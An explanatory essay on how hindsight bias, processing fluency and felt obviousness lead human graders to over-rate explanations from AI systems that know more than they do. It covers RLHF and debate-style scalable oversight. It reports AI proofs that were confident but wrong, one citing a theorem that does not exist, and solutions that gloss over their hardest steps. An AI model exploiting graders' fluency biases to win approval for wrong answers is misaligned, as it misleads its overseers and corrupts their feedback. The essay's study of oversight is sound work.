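# How felt obviousness affects human grading of superhuman AI explanations

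## What graders judge when an explanation comes from a system that knows more

Felt obviousness is the sense, after reading an explanation, that it is plainly right or that one could have predicted it. Psychologists have studied its components for decades. It now matters in practice for artificial intelligence because people grade explanations from systems that know more than they do. A grader is anyone who judges whether an answer or explanation is correct or good. A superhuman explanation accounts for something the grader could not have worked out and cannot fully check. Felt obviousness may lead graders to rate such explanations too highly, whether or not they are correct.

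For example, OpenAI (2026) announced in May that one of its models had disproved a conjecture about the unit distance problem, which the mathematician Paul Erdős posed in 1946. The problem is to find the largest number of pairs, among n points on a plane, that can lie exactly one unit apart. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* gives the example of nine dots, where a straight line yields eight such pairs and a three-by-three grid yields twelve. Erdős showed that a grid with carefully chosen spacing yields slightly more pairs than a simple grid, and he conjectured that nobody could improve on that. The model found an arrangement with more pairs by building a lattice in a higher dimension and flattening it onto the plane.

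OpenAI asked outside mathematicians to verify the proof, and it held up. Then the result began to look easy. Scientific American described it as, in hindsight, a straightforward approach using existing tools. Melanie Matchett Wood, a Harvard mathematician who commented on the proof, said that the experts who gathered to parse it would have found a counterexample if they had spent the same time looking for one. Wood may well be right, since most people in the field believed the conjecture and few had tried to disprove it, but nobody can test her claim now that those experts have read the answer.

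They could at least check the proof, which most readers of the magazine could not do, though the picture of a flattened lattice may leave those readers feeling that they see why it works. So whether an explanation is superhuman depends on the reader. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson described a milder case in *The QMA Singularity* (2025). He needed to track how close the largest eigenvalue of a matrix came to 1, and GPT-5 suggested adding up 1/(1 − λ) over all the eigenvalues λ, a sum that shoots up as any of them approaches 1 from below. Aaronson judged the idea "Obvious with hindsight", but he had also confirmed without AI help that it worked. A grader who couldn't confirm it would have only the feeling of obviousness to go on.

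### What depends on the grades

Developers use human grades both to measure what a model can do and to train it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare a model's outputs, and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that this method relies on people evaluating outputs, and asks what happens once the outputs exceed human understanding. A systematic error by graders would then affect the model's behaviour as well as its score.

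Expert graders err in both directions. First Proof, a project in which mathematicians test AI systems on research problems with unpublished solutions, released its first ten problems in February 2026. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) reports that the company initially believed its attempt at the second problem was likely correct, but changed its mind after reading the official commentary and the community's analysis. The organisers had also run models on the ten problems. According to Scientific American, they got a confident proof for every problem but only two were correct, so a grader who relied on confidence alone would have accepted eight wrong proofs.

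The opposite error occurred in theoretical physics. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 50 unpublished research calculations and at first marked several answers from the best agent, GPT-6 Astra, as wrong. They then consulted the experts who had contributed the problems and found subtle errors in the experts' own solutions. After the corrections, Astra had 49 of the 50 right. The grading compared only final answers, so the incident isn't evidence about how explanations persuade. It does show that the answer key can be the source of error when the system under test is better at the task than the people who wrote the key.

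In scalable oversight, weaker judges try to check the work of more capable AI systems. In a debate, two AI advisers argue for opposing answers before a judge; in a consultancy, one adviser argues for one answer and the judge decides whether to believe it. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the judge in a debate assesses the arguments rather than the underlying task. This is the method's appeal, but it also makes felt obviousness especially important, because the judge has little to go on besides how the arguments strike them. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds progress in limited scenarios but no documented case of a frontier laboratory using such protocols in production, where most grading is still ordinary human grading.

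### Truth, understanding and novelty

Someone who reads an explanation and thinks "of course" may be judging whether it is true, whether they understand it, or whether it was new or hard to find. These judgments can differ, and First Proof's second batch, from June 2026, has examples of most combinations. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) had 30 expert mathematicians referee 39 AI solutions to ten problems, with at least two referees for each solution. They asked about correctness, novelty and the quality of the exposition separately, and told the referees to give correctness the most weight. Referees were to rate a correct and comprehensible solution no lower than "minor revisions", however bad the writing or the citations.

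Some correct solutions were hard to follow. One answer to a problem in computability theory was so pedantic in places that the referees lost track of the argument, and Moskowitz reports in *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI* that some correct solutions took a mathematician hours to decipher.

Other explanations were easy to follow but false. On a problem by the geometer Larry Guth, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro derived the required result in a trivial step from a theorem it claimed to quote from one of Guth's earlier papers, but that paper contains no such theorem. All three referees noticed this because they knew the literature. Nothing in the deduction would have alerted a reader who didn't.

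A solution could also be correct without being new. Three systems solved a problem about Möbius bands by translating a published proof by the problem's author, Richard Schwartz, in places line by line and without proper credit. Judgments of difficulty depended on who made them. The two mathematicians who contributed the computability problem said their solution had taken them several days, while a referee thought an expert who knew certain earlier papers well could do it in a few hours. The referee may have been right, but made that estimate with a solution to hand.

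Abouzaid and colleagues report that the AI systems tended to treat routine steps in meticulous detail and gloss over the most difficult ones, sometimes with an appeal to "standard arguments". This makes the three questions easier to confuse, because nearly everything a grader checks in such a solution is right and reads smoothly, and the doubtful part is short. Reading that part properly takes a lot of work. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes how First Proof's third batch, in October 2026, accounted for that work in its scoring by allowing negative marks for a wrong solution, while a blank page received zero.

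### Four ways a thing can come to seem clear

Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an outcome as more foreseeable or inevitable once one knows it. Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, give the example of a voter who put Barack Obama's chances at about 60% in August 2008 and who, after the victory in November, decides that they must have been at least 80% back then. The bias has three components:

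- Distorted memory ("I said it would happen"): the voter misremembers the earlier estimate as higher than it was.
- Inevitability ("it had to happen"): the voter comes to believe that, given the state of the economy, no other result was possible.
- Foreseeability ("I knew it would happen"): the voter credits themselves with having been able to predict it.

Researchers can measure the components of hindsight bias separately. Groß and Bayen (2021), in *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, had people rate everyday scenarios before and after learning how they ended. Participants rated how far they agreed that the outcome was essentially determined under the circumstances (inevitability) and that they knew how the situation would turn out (foreseeability). They also tried to recall their earlier expectations (memory). Graders of AI explanations seldom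 write down a prediction beforehand, so memory distortion hardly applies to them. The other two components apply more readily. A sense of inevitability bears on graders' judgment of whether the explanation is true, and a sense of foreseeability bears on their judgment of whether it was hard to find.

Processing fluency is how easy it feels to read, understand or bring something to mind. *Using a signal detection approach to understand the impacts of processing fluency* (Fort and Shulman, 2024) compares it to finding an exam easy and concluding that one did well, which is often true but sometimes badly wrong. *Fluency, prediction and motivation* distinguishes perceptual ease, as with a legible typeface, from conceptual ease, as with an idea that fits what the reader already knows. Simple words and repetition also increase fluency, and a writer can use both in a false claim as easily as in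 a true one. Roese and Vohs describe the resulting mistake as taking "easy" for "certain".

The aha experience is the feeling of sudden understanding, usually accompanied by pleasure and certainty. For example, a crossword solver stuck on the clue "flower" realises that it can mean a thing that flows, thinks of a river's name, and feels certain of the answer before checking it against the crossing letters. The aha experience may be related to fluency. *Is it all about the feeling?* describes a model in which unexpectedly easy processing triggers a brief pleasure that people then use to make intuitive judgments.

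The illusion of explanatory depth is people's belief that they understand how something works better than they can explain it. A person can be sure they know how a zip works until someone asks what the slider does to the teeth. A reader with this illusion is wrong about their own understanding, and this can happen even when the explanation is true.

### Measuring whether graders can tell right from wrong

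To measure how an explanation affects graders, an experimenter needs a set of correct and wrong answers and a record of which ones the graders accept. The hit rate H is the share of correct answers that graders accept, and the false acceptance rate F is the share of wrong answers that they accept.

Neither share means much alone. A grader who accepts everything has a perfect hit rate. Signal detection theory, which Fort and Shulman apply to misinformation, therefore separates how well people distinguish true from false from their general readiness to answer "true". The ability to distinguish is called sensitivity, and the formula is

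d' = z(H) − z(F).

For a given share, the function z finds the point on a standard bell curve that has that share of the area under the curve to its left, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Half the area lies to the left of the middle, so z(0.50) = 0. About 84% lies to the left of the point one standard deviation above the middle, so z(0.84) is about 1, and by symmetry z(0.16) is about −1.

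A simple model of the grader explains the use of z. It assumes that each answer gives the grader an impression of rightness. These impressions follow a bell curve centred on 0 for wrong answers and an equally wide one centred on a higher value d' for correct answers, and the grader accepts any answer whose impression exceeds a threshold t. Then z(F) = −t and z(H) = d' − t. Subtracting z(F) from z(H) cancels the threshold and leaves d', the distance between the two curves. The threshold reflects leniency, the grader's general readiness to accept answers, right or wrong. The average of z(H) and z(F) is a convenient measure of leniency. It is zero when the grader leans neither way and positive when the grader leans towards accepting.

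The two can differ. Suppose graders see 100 correct and 100 wrong answers, first without explanations and then with two kinds of explanation.

| What graders see | H | F | Sensitivity d' | Leniency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers alone | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Answers with explanations that make everything seem plausible | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| Answers with explanations that expose errors | 0.84 | 0.16 | 1.99 | 0.00 |

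Both kinds of explanation raise the hit rate by 15 points, so an experimenter who tested only correct answers would report the same success for each. With the merely plausible explanations, though, graders also accept 50 wrong answers, up from 31. They accept answers more readily without getting better at telling right from wrong. Of the answers they accept, 63% are correct, down from 69%.

All of this assumes that somebody knows which answers are correct. Experimenters usually handle this by choosing questions with known answers and graders who lack the knowledge to find them. In mathematics, computer-checked proofs can now establish correctness without a human grader.

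There are three views of how felt obviousness affects graders' leniency and sensitivity. On the first, the feeling is no evidence of correctness, because a good explanation of a wrong answer produces it as readily as a good explanation of a right one. It therefore makes graders more lenient without changing their sensitivity. On the second, the feeling is useful evidence, because true explanations tend to fit together and read more easily than false ones, so graders who heed it tell right from wrong better than those who ignore it. On the third, the feeling misleads graders into being too strict, because they mark down correct explanations that look trivial once read and reject correct ones that never feel obvious.

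## The case that feeling obvious is no evidence of being right

A feeling is evidence for a claim only if it occurs more often when the claim is true than when it is false. Suppose that half of a set of findings are true, and that 80% of the true ones strike readers as obvious. If 80% of the false ones do as well, a finding that feels obvious still has a 50% chance of being true. If 60% of the false ones do, the chance rises to 57%, so the feeling is weak evidence. Showing that felt obviousness is worthless as evidence therefore requires showing that false claims sound obvious about as often as true ones, not just that some false claims sound obvious. Researchers have tested this by showing people either a finding or its opposite, since the two can't both be right.

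### Findings and their opposites

In 1949, the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld gave the best-known demonstration that false claims can feel obvious. In a review of *The American Soldier*, a study of more than 600,000 soldiers of the Second World War, he listed the opposite of what the researchers had found. He asked why anyone should spend so much money and energy on establishing such obvious things, and only then revealed that every statement was false. Grogan-Kaylor's *Everything Is Obvious Once You Know The Answer* quotes part of the list. These false statements included that better educated men showed more neurotic symptoms than less educated men, that soldiers from the country were usually in better spirits than those from the city, and that Southerners coped better than Northerners with the heat of the South Sea Islands.

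Each statement on the list feels obvious because a reason for it comes to mind at once. *Hindsight Devalues Science*, on Read the Sequences, retells the list from a psychology textbook with the reasons written out: intellectuals were less prepared for the stresses of battle than street-smart men, and Southerners were used to hot weather.

Critics really did make this complaint. A reviewer in Partisan Review (1949) dismissed most of *The American Soldier* as a "ponderous demonstration" of facts, for example that front-line troops resent those in the rear and that married privates worry more about their families than single ones do. The book did report those findings, but Lazarsfeld's list suggests that the reviewer might have been just as unimpressed by their opposites.

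Unlike Lazarsfeld, Daphna Baratz measured people's reactions, in a 1983 study at Stanford University. According to Read the Sequences, she showed college students pairs of supposed findings, one true and the other its opposite. One true finding was that people spend a larger share of their income in prosperous times than in a recession. Students rated both the true findings and their opposites as what they would have predicted. The educational psychologist N. L. Gage concluded from work of this kind that people tend to regard as obvious "almost any reasonable statement made about human behavior" (quoted in Education Week's *Column One*, 1991).

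Gage's claim covers only reasonable statements about human behaviour, where common sense often has a pair of opposing sayings. Macmillan's *Why Do Psychology?*, a textbook chapter, describes a demonstration that uses one such pair. The teacher tells half a group that separation weakens romantic attraction ("out of sight, out of mind") and the other half that it strengthens it ("absence makes the heart grow fonder"). Most people in each half find what they heard unsurprising. Each person hears only one version, and a grader with a single explanation to read is usually in the same position. Mathematics has fewer such pairs of sayings, so it isn't clear how far Gage's claim extends to proofs.

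Beins (2020), in *Is Psychology the Science of the Obvious?*, describes an exercise in which students guess the result of each of 15 published studies from a short list of possible results. Overall, they always score at chance level, and psychologists with doctorates have done no better. The students then work in pairs and come up with plausible explanations even for the wrong results.

But the students' scores varied widely between studies. Three quarters of them correctly predicted that people under stress are likely to gain weight. On five studies that Beins sets out in full, each with three possible results, only 14% to 25% chose correctly, when guessing would give about 33%, so the students' intuitions misled them on those studies. An average at chance level can therefore combine topics on which intuition is good with topics on which it is bad, and a teacher who chose other studies could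 get a different average. Lazarsfeld's list is an extreme case of this problem, because he was free to pick the findings that would sound most natural in reverse.

### What an outcome does to the facts before it

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured how much being told an outcome changes people's estimate of how likely it was. In the first experiment in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003), students in Israel read a roughly 150-word passage about a historical event or a clinical case, followed by four possible outcomes. One passage described the war between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. A "before" group read only the passage. Four "after" groups also read a sentence that presented one of the outcomes as true, with a different outcome for each group, so three of those groups were told a false outcome. All the students then estimated how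 probable each outcome had been, given the passage.

The results for one set of students, with 20 people in each group, were as follows.

| Outcome | Average probability from the "before" group | Average probability from the group told it had happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory (the true outcome) | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
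| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

The figures in the last column add up to 171%, although only one of the four outcomes could have happened. Fischhoff ran six versions of the experiment with different passages and students, which gave 24 comparisons like the four in the table. In all 24, people who read that an outcome had happened gave it a higher probability than the "before" group did, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

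False reports clearly had an effect, but it may have been slightly smaller than that of true ones. In the four versions for which Fischhoff gives full figures, the probability assigned to the reported outcome rose by an average of 17 points when the report was true and 12 points when it was false. Only four of the outcomes were true, so the gap could easily be chance. Still, the feeling is no evidence only if the two effects are equal, and the experiment doesn't establish that.

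Learning the outcome also changed which facts students thought mattered. They rated the relevance of each fact in the passage on a seven-point scale. Students who read of a British victory gave an average rating of 5.78 to the fact that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. The average was 4.11 among students who read of a Gurkha victory and 4.28 among those who read of no outcome. Similarly, a grader who reads a diagnosis could then feel that the symptoms it mentions were always the important ones.

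People couldn't undo the effect when Fischhoff asked them to. In a second experiment, 80 students read an outcome and tried to answer as if they hadn't known it. Their estimates for the reported outcome were still 9.2 points higher than those of people who hadn't known. In a third, 94 students guessed the answers of other students who hadn't known the outcome, and the difference was 8.7 points. The First Proof referee made the same kind of judgment when estimating how quickly an expert could solve the computability problem.

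These experiments are weaker evidence on whether readers accept wrong answers, because the students had no reason to doubt that the reported outcome had happened. Fischhoff asked them only how probable it had been, whereas a grader has to decide whether the answer is right. The shift was also moderate. Only 2.1% of people in the "after" groups gave the reported outcome a probability of 100%.

Part of the shift may be reasonable. Fischhoff points out that a judge who knew of four such wars, two of which the Gurkhas won, could properly raise the estimate above 50% after hearing of another Gurkha victory. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* describes a 2023 experiment in which people who learned the true values of some objects showed hindsight bias about others of the same kind. They misremembered their earlier estimates for those objects, but they also became better at estimating new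 ones. People can therefore feel they knew something all along while their knowledge is improving. This can't make the shifts in Fischhoff's false-report groups accurate, though, because those students had learned something untrue.

In 1977 Paul Slovic and Fischhoff extended the work to scientific results, which are closer to what graders of AI explanations read. *Considering Alternative Outcomes of Research* (Munnich, Adolfo and colleagues, 2023) summarises the design. All participants read how an experiment worked. A hindsight group then learned its result, while a foresight group considered the same result as a hypothetical. The hindsight group found the result less surprising and thought it more likely to recur if the experiment were repeated. This second measure is closer to a judgment of truth than Fischhoff's earlier one, since a result that fails to recur may not have been real. When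 Slovic and Fischhoff also asked the hindsight group to explain how the experiment could have come out the opposite way, the bias shrank but didn't disappear.

### Explanations for real and reversed findings

Graders usually read an explanation as well as an answer. Two 1995 studies are closely relevant to them because the researchers varied both whether a finding was real and whether it came with an explanation. Both studies used research on teaching, which critics often say proves the obvious.

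Wong (1995), in *Research on Teaching*, recruited 1,215 volunteers in Singapore and the San Francisco Bay Area to rate how obvious 12 findings seemed. The findings were about how what teachers do relates to how pupils perform. Some volunteers first tried to pick the real finding from a pair of opposites. Others read a single finding, either real or reversed, and a further group read one with an explanation. The volunteers could not always tell the real findings from their opposites, and explanations tended to make findings seem more obvious. Knowledge about teaching had no consistent effect on the ratings.

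Wong's volunteers rated how obvious a finding was, not whether it was true. Someone may call a finding obvious because they already believed it, or because they can now see how it might come about, even if they still doubt it. The increase in obviousness would be some guide to which findings were real if explanations raised it more for real findings than for reversed ones, but no guide if they raised it equally for both. People could not always pick the real finding, but they may have been able to some of the time.

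Townsend (1995), in *Effects of Accuracy and Plausibility in Predicting Results of Research Findings*, asked 220 educational psychology students, some of them student teachers or experienced teachers, to judge how predictable 16 findings about classroom teaching were. Half the findings were real and half were false, and each appeared either alone or with a plausible supporting statement. Participants were as likely to predict the false findings as the real ones, and they tended to be more likely to agree with a finding when it came with a supporting explanation. Teachers did much the same as the other participants. Townsend concluded that the feeling of obviousness is untrustworthy and not a legitimate basis for judging the merits of educational research.

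Townsend's participants thus had a sensitivity close to zero, and explanations tended to make them more lenient, as this view predicts.

Agreement is closer to belief than obviousness is, but Townsend's participants were judging whether they would have predicted a finding. They had no data or argument to check beyond a statement of support. A grader who looks for errors in a long explanation has more information to judge from, at least when they know enough to follow it.

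The design also assumes that false findings can be explained as plausibly as true ones, which the rival view disputes. Townsend supplied plausible support for both. If true findings are generally easier to explain well, this removed their advantage before anyone started judging. The experiment is therefore a reasonable model of a consultancy in which the adviser has to argue for a wrong answer as persuasively as possible, but a poorer model of an adviser who is trying to be right and sometimes fails, since that adviser's mistakes might come with worse explanations.

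### How an explanation hides the alternatives

Fischhoff's preferred explanation of the bias is that when readers learn an outcome, they immediately combine it with what they already know about the situation to form a coherent whole. This changes how relevant the facts seem. If they then ask how likely the outcome was, it seems to fit the situation well, and they struggle to imagine a different one. They may not notice that their view has changed, because making sense of things comes so naturally.

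Fischhoff also considered other explanations. Readers may reason backwards from the outcome to the situation and so miss other ways events could have gone. He compared this to solving a maze from the exit, which hides the places where someone starting at the entrance would get lost. Or readers may start by giving the known outcome a probability of 100% and then lower it too little.

An explanation from someone else should add to the effect, because the reader doesn't have to work one out. Munnich and colleagues describe a 2011 experiment by Maguire and others about a person who overslept on the day of an important meeting. Some participants were given a plausible explanation, such as a power cut that stopped the alarm clock, and others had to think of their own. Those who were given one found the event less surprising.

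Evidence also suggests that the ease of imagining an alternative affects how likely it seems. In 2002, Sanna and others returned to the British–Gurkha war and asked people for thoughts about how it could have ended differently. People who had to give two thoughts considered the alternative more likely than those who had to give ten. Munnich and colleagues report that the reasoning behind this test was that a couple of reasons come to mind easily, but ten are hard to find, and people take the difficulty as a sign that the alternative is implausible. Ease seems to matter for obviousness too. The dissertation *Pursuing an availability-heuristic explanation of lay evaluations of social psychological research findings* found that how obvious people judge a finding to be is related to how easily they can come up with examples.

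This account applies whether or not the explanation is true. A reader can fit a false outcome into a coherent story, which makes the alternatives just as hard to see. The problem may be worse with a superhuman explanation, because a grader who could not have worked out the answer probably had few alternatives in mind before reading it.

### The replication record

Fischhoff's experiments used small groups, often about 20 people, so larger replications are important evidence of whether his findings hold up. Researchers who run them usually report the size of hindsight bias as d, the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations. This is different from d', which measures a grader's sensitivity. If estimates follow a bell curve, a d of 0.60 means that about 73% of people who know the outcome give it a higher probability than the average person who doesn't. With no bias, the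 figure would be 50%.

Chen, Kwan and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, closely repeated two of the classic experiments and found the bias in both. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replication attempts, lists 890 participants and an average d of 0.60 for their repeat of Fischhoff's second experiment, and 608 participants and an average d of 0.40 for their repeat of Slovic and Fischhoff's first experiment.

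In *A Preregistered Replication Study Of Fischhoff (1975)*, Seda and colleagues (2025) later repeated Fischhoff's second experiment too, with 431 people in Brazil and an analysis plan fixed in advance. They found no significant difference between people who knew an outcome and people who didn't, and the effect pooled across all their comparisons was only d = 0.12. Sample size alone is unlikely to explain the contrast with Chen and colleagues. If the 431 people were split evenly between one foresight group and four outcome groups, each group had about 86 people, which would normally be enough to detect an effect of 0.60, though not one of 0.12.

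FORRT lists another failed replication, by Pinto in 2024. Like the replication by Seda and colleagues, it added an investigation of depressive symptoms to Fischhoff's experiment, and its main result is worded almost identically. The two may well describe the same data, so it would be unwise to count them as separate failures.

The evidence for hindsight bias doesn't depend on this one experiment. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), a retrospective on Fischhoff's original paper, reports that later studies found the bias in a wide variety of experimental and real-world settings. The failure in Brazil mainly casts doubt on how large and dependable the effect is when people read about unfamiliar events that don't concern them. Many grading tasks are similar, so that doubt is relevant here.

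The evidence that explanations add to the bias is thinner. Munnich and colleagues tested it directly with four published psychology studies, including one on television and language delay in toddlers. They assigned people to three groups:

- A foresight group explained why a particular result might occur, without knowing that it was the actual one.
- A hindsight group learned the actual result and explained it themselves.
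- A third group read both the actual result and a ready-made explanation.

Everyone then explained how the study could have come out differently and rated how hard the explaining was. They also rated how surprising the actual result was and how likely a repeat of the study was to produce it.

The first experiment had 112 participants from an online labour market. The foresight group was the most surprised by all four results, as the researchers had predicted, but the differences were statistically reliable for only one. The groups did not differ reliably in how likely they thought the results were to recur. The second experiment, with 166 psychology students, showed no reliable differences in surprise. The students who had read an explanation were on average slightly *more* surprised than the foresight group by every result. The groups differed reliably in how likely they thought a result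 was to recur for only one study, and the highest ratings for that study came from students who hadn't received a ready-made explanation.

The experiments also did not support the proposed mechanism, that an explanation makes alternatives hard to imagine. If it did, people who had read an explanation should have struggled most to explain a different result. In the first experiment, they found this easier than the foresight group did for all four studies. In the second, they found it harder, but the difference was not reliable.

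Munnich and colleagues suggest that their procedure may have removed the bias, because everyone had to explain an alternative immediately after thinking about the actual result. This fits with Slovic and Fischhoff's finding that a similar task reduced the bias but didn't eliminate it. Wong didn't ask her volunteers to explain an alternative, which may be why explanations had an effect in her study.

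Another weakness of the comparison between the groups is that all three had an explanation in mind when they gave their ratings. Even the foresight group had just explained the actual result, though they didn't know it was the actual one. The experiments therefore could not show the effect of having no explanation, which makes them weak evidence against Wong and Townsend, who compared findings with and without explanations.

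### From obviousness to belief

Graders might not believe a false finding even if an explanation makes it feel obvious. Munnich and colleagues had the same people rate how surprising a result was and how likely it was to recur. In the first experiment, people who were less surprised by a result tended to think it more likely to recur, with correlations between −0.24 and −0.47 across the four studies. The same was true of three of the four studies in the second experiment. So people tend to trust results that don't surprise them, but these correlations can't show that the lack of surprise caused the trust. For example, someone who already believed that television delays toddlers' speech would be unsurprised by that result and expect it to recur.

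An older experiment comes closer to showing that explanations themselves change beliefs. As Munnich and colleagues recount it, Anderson and others gave people data in 1980 suggesting either that taking risks makes someone a better firefighter or that it makes them a worse one. After the participants explained the pattern, the experimenters told them the data were fake. Both groups still believed the conclusion they had explained. Since the two conclusions were opposites, at least one group held a false belief. However, these participants wrote their own explanations, and a grader who reads someone else's may be less committed to it.

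In *Acceptance of anomalous research findings*, participants read an article about a therapy and rated from 0 to 100% how strongly they believed that it worked. When the article didn't discuss whether the therapy was plausible, the average rating was 63% for an implausible therapy and 69% for a plausible one. When the article explained why the results supporting the implausible therapy were questionable, that therapy's average rating fell to 48.5%. So readers who hadn't noticed the problem themselves did take it into account when it was pointed out.

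## The case that ease of understanding is a useful sign of truth

The case for trusting felt obviousness is that, outside experiments like Townsend's, true claims are usually easier to understand than false ones. Most everyday statements that are easy to understand are true, and people's sudden insights are right more often than their other answers.

### What the feeling could be worth

Suppose that half of the explanations a grader reads are correct, and that 70% of the correct ones and 30% of the wrong ones feel obvious. Out of 100 explanations, 35 correct ones and 15 wrong ones feel obvious, so an obvious explanation is correct 70% of the time. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same answer:

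P(correct | obvious) = (0.70 × 0.50) / (0.70 × 0.50 + 0.30 × 0.50) = 0.70.

An explanation that doesn't feel obvious is correct only 30% of the time. A grader who accepted every explanation that felt obvious and rejected the rest would have a sensitivity of 1.05, compared with zero for someone tossing a coin.

The answer also depends on how many explanations are correct to begin with.

| Share of all explanations that are correct | Chance that an obvious one is correct | Chance that a non-obvious one is correct |
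|---|---|---|
| 90% | 95% | 79% |
| 50% | 70% | 30% |
| 20% | 37% | 10% |

The bottom row uses the success rate of the models that the First Proof organisers ran, which solved two out of ten problems. At that rate, a proof that felt obvious would still probably be wrong. In the top row, a grader who accepted everything would be right 90% of the time, while one who accepted only the explanations that felt obvious would be right 70% of the time. So even if a grader's feeling of obviousness is informative, the grader also needs a rough idea of how reliable the system is.

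The figures of 70% and 30% are invented, and training a model on human approval could change both of them.

### How people learn to trust ease

The psychologist Christian Unkelbach argued that people learn from experience to treat easy statements as true. *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth* (Reber and Unkelbach, 2010) describes one of his experiments from 2007, in which participants first saw statements they already knew to be true or false, in colours that made some easy to read and others hard. For one group, all the easy statements were true ("A day has 24 h.") and all the hard ones were false ("Aluminum is heavier than gold."). For another group, the easy statements were false and the hard ones were true.

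Everyone then judged statements they were unlikely to know about, such as one on how cactuses reproduce. The first group more often called the easy statements true, and the second group the hard ones. The reversal carried over when the experimenters made statements easier by repeating them rather than by changing their colour. *The Learned Interpretation of Cognitive Fluency* (Unkelbach, 2006) had already reported a similar reversal in a memory task, where trained participants tended to say they had seen the harder items before.

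Ease therefore has no fixed meaning, so if people normally read it as a sign of truth, they presumably learned to do so. They would have learned this only if easy statements were mostly true. Brashier and Marsh support this premise in their review *Judging Truth*, where they hold that most of the information people meet in daily life is true, and that statements that feel easy to understand are more likely to be true than ones that feel strange or difficult.

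The argument is reasonable but indirect. Unkelbach's training showed that people can learn to link ease with truth within a single session, but it did not show whether the link normally comes from daily life.

People also adjust how much they rely on ease when they find out how well it works. In experiments in *When Fluency Signals Truth*, participants relied on it more after it had led them to valid judgments and less after it had misled them. Someone who marks arithmetic homework gets this feedback regularly. A grader who can't check an explanation may never learn that it was wrong, so they may keep trusting ease as much as they do with newspaper articles and recipes.

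### Whether ease separates true statements from false ones

Reber and Unkelbach also made the case with Bayes' rule. They considered statements that a person has met before, since repetition makes a statement easier to process. They assumed that repetition has the same effect on true and false statements, so that P(fluent | true) = P(fluent | false). These two terms then cancel, which leaves

P(true | fluent) = P(true).

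If most of the statements a person has encountered are true, they will usually be right to believe one that is easy to understand. For example, if 90% of the statements they have encountered are true, 90% of the statements they find easy to understand will also be true.

But under the same assumption, 90% of the statements that *don't* feel fluent are also true. The calculation justifies leniency, a general readiness to believe what one reads, but it doesn't show that fluency helps separate true statements from false ones. So it doesn't help a grader decide which of two AI explanations to accept.

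A reviewer of the paper tried a different calculation, which Reber and Unkelbach printed in a footnote. The reviewer counted all possible statements and assumed that only 1 in 1,000 is true, and that a third of true statements and 1 in 1,000 false ones are fluent. Under these assumptions, fluency raises the probability that a statement is true from 0.1% to about 25%. That makes fluency very strong evidence, but a fluent statement is still more likely to be false. Reber and Unkelbach replied that they were concerned only with statements a person has already encountered. That restriction suits everyday beliefs, but a superhuman explanation is usually new to the person grading it.

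The feeling can improve sensitivity only if true statements are easier to process than false ones. Reber and Unkelbach gave two reasons to expect this. First, there is only one correct height for the pyramid of Cheops but any number of wrong ones, so people should come across the correct figure more often than any particular wrong one. Second, true statements have to be consistent with one another. People seem to sense this kind of fit. In experiments by Sascha Topolinski and others, people processed three words more easily when the words had a hidden connection, even if they weren't aware of it. For example, "cottage", "Swiss" and "cake" all go with "cheese".

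The consistency argument is the better one for explanations. A false claim in a long explanation may clash with another claim or with something the reader knows, and the reader may feel the clash before they can say what is wrong. In 2010, though, Reber and Unkelbach acknowledged that they had no empirical evidence that false statements are less fluent.

### Believed truth and actual truth

Eleven years later, Reber and three other psychologists tested the idea in five experiments with 712 people in total (Nahon, Teige-Mocigemba and colleagues, 2021, *Truth feels easy*). Participants found true statements and calculations easier to read than false ones. They also found calculations that people generally know to be true easier to listen to. In the last experiment, the effect did not depend on how familiar the statements were.

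One of the experiments, a large preregistered replication, also included statements whose truth the participants didn't know. Among these, true statements were no easier to read than false ones. Nahon and colleagues concluded that statements are easier to read when people believe them, whether or not they are true.

How far to trust the feeling of obviousness probably depends most on whether the grader has correct beliefs about the subject. Within a grader's own field, most of their beliefs are correct, so a statement that reads awkwardly may well be wrong. The referees who noticed that Larry Guth's paper did not contain the theorem attributed to it had this knowledge of their field. Outside their field, graders have few relevant beliefs for a false statement to clash with. Correct and wrong explanations would then feel obvious about equally often, and the gap between 70% and 30% would shrink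 towards zero. If graders share a mistaken belief, the gap could even reverse. Most mathematicians in the field believed Erdős's conjecture about unit distances, so before it was disproved, a statement that it was true would probably have read more easily than a statement that it was false.

However, Nahon and colleagues tested single statements and sums. In an explanation, a reader might notice that the tenth line contradicts the third without knowing anything else about the subject, and the experiments don't address that possibility. The evidence on statements of unknown truth comes from only one of the five experiments.

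People don't seem to rely less on ease when they lack knowledge. *Modeling the link between the plausibility of statements and the truth effect* (Aktepe and Heck, 2025) reports that people judge a statement as truer when they have seen it before, and that this effect is usually larger for ambiguous statements. Ease may therefore sway graders most when they work outside their own field, where it is least informative about truth.

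Warnings may not help much either. Reber and Unkelbach describe an experiment in which people learned that one of two speakers, a man and a woman, always said false things, and then heard statements from both. Later, they were more likely to judge the false speaker's statements true than new ones. They had apparently forgotten who said what, but the statements still felt familiar.

Some sources of ease affect judgments of truth less reliably than repetition does. In an experiment by Reber and Norbert Schwarz, people read statements in black or yellow on a white background. According to *Processing of veracity cues* (2025), they judged the black statements true more often than chance, whether or not they were actually true, and the yellow ones at chance level. *Multinomial models of the repetition-based truth effect* (2026) notes that the effect of repetition is very robust but that experiments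 with visual contrast have had mixed results. An AI explanation that repeats its main claim may therefore influence graders more than one that is merely well laid out.

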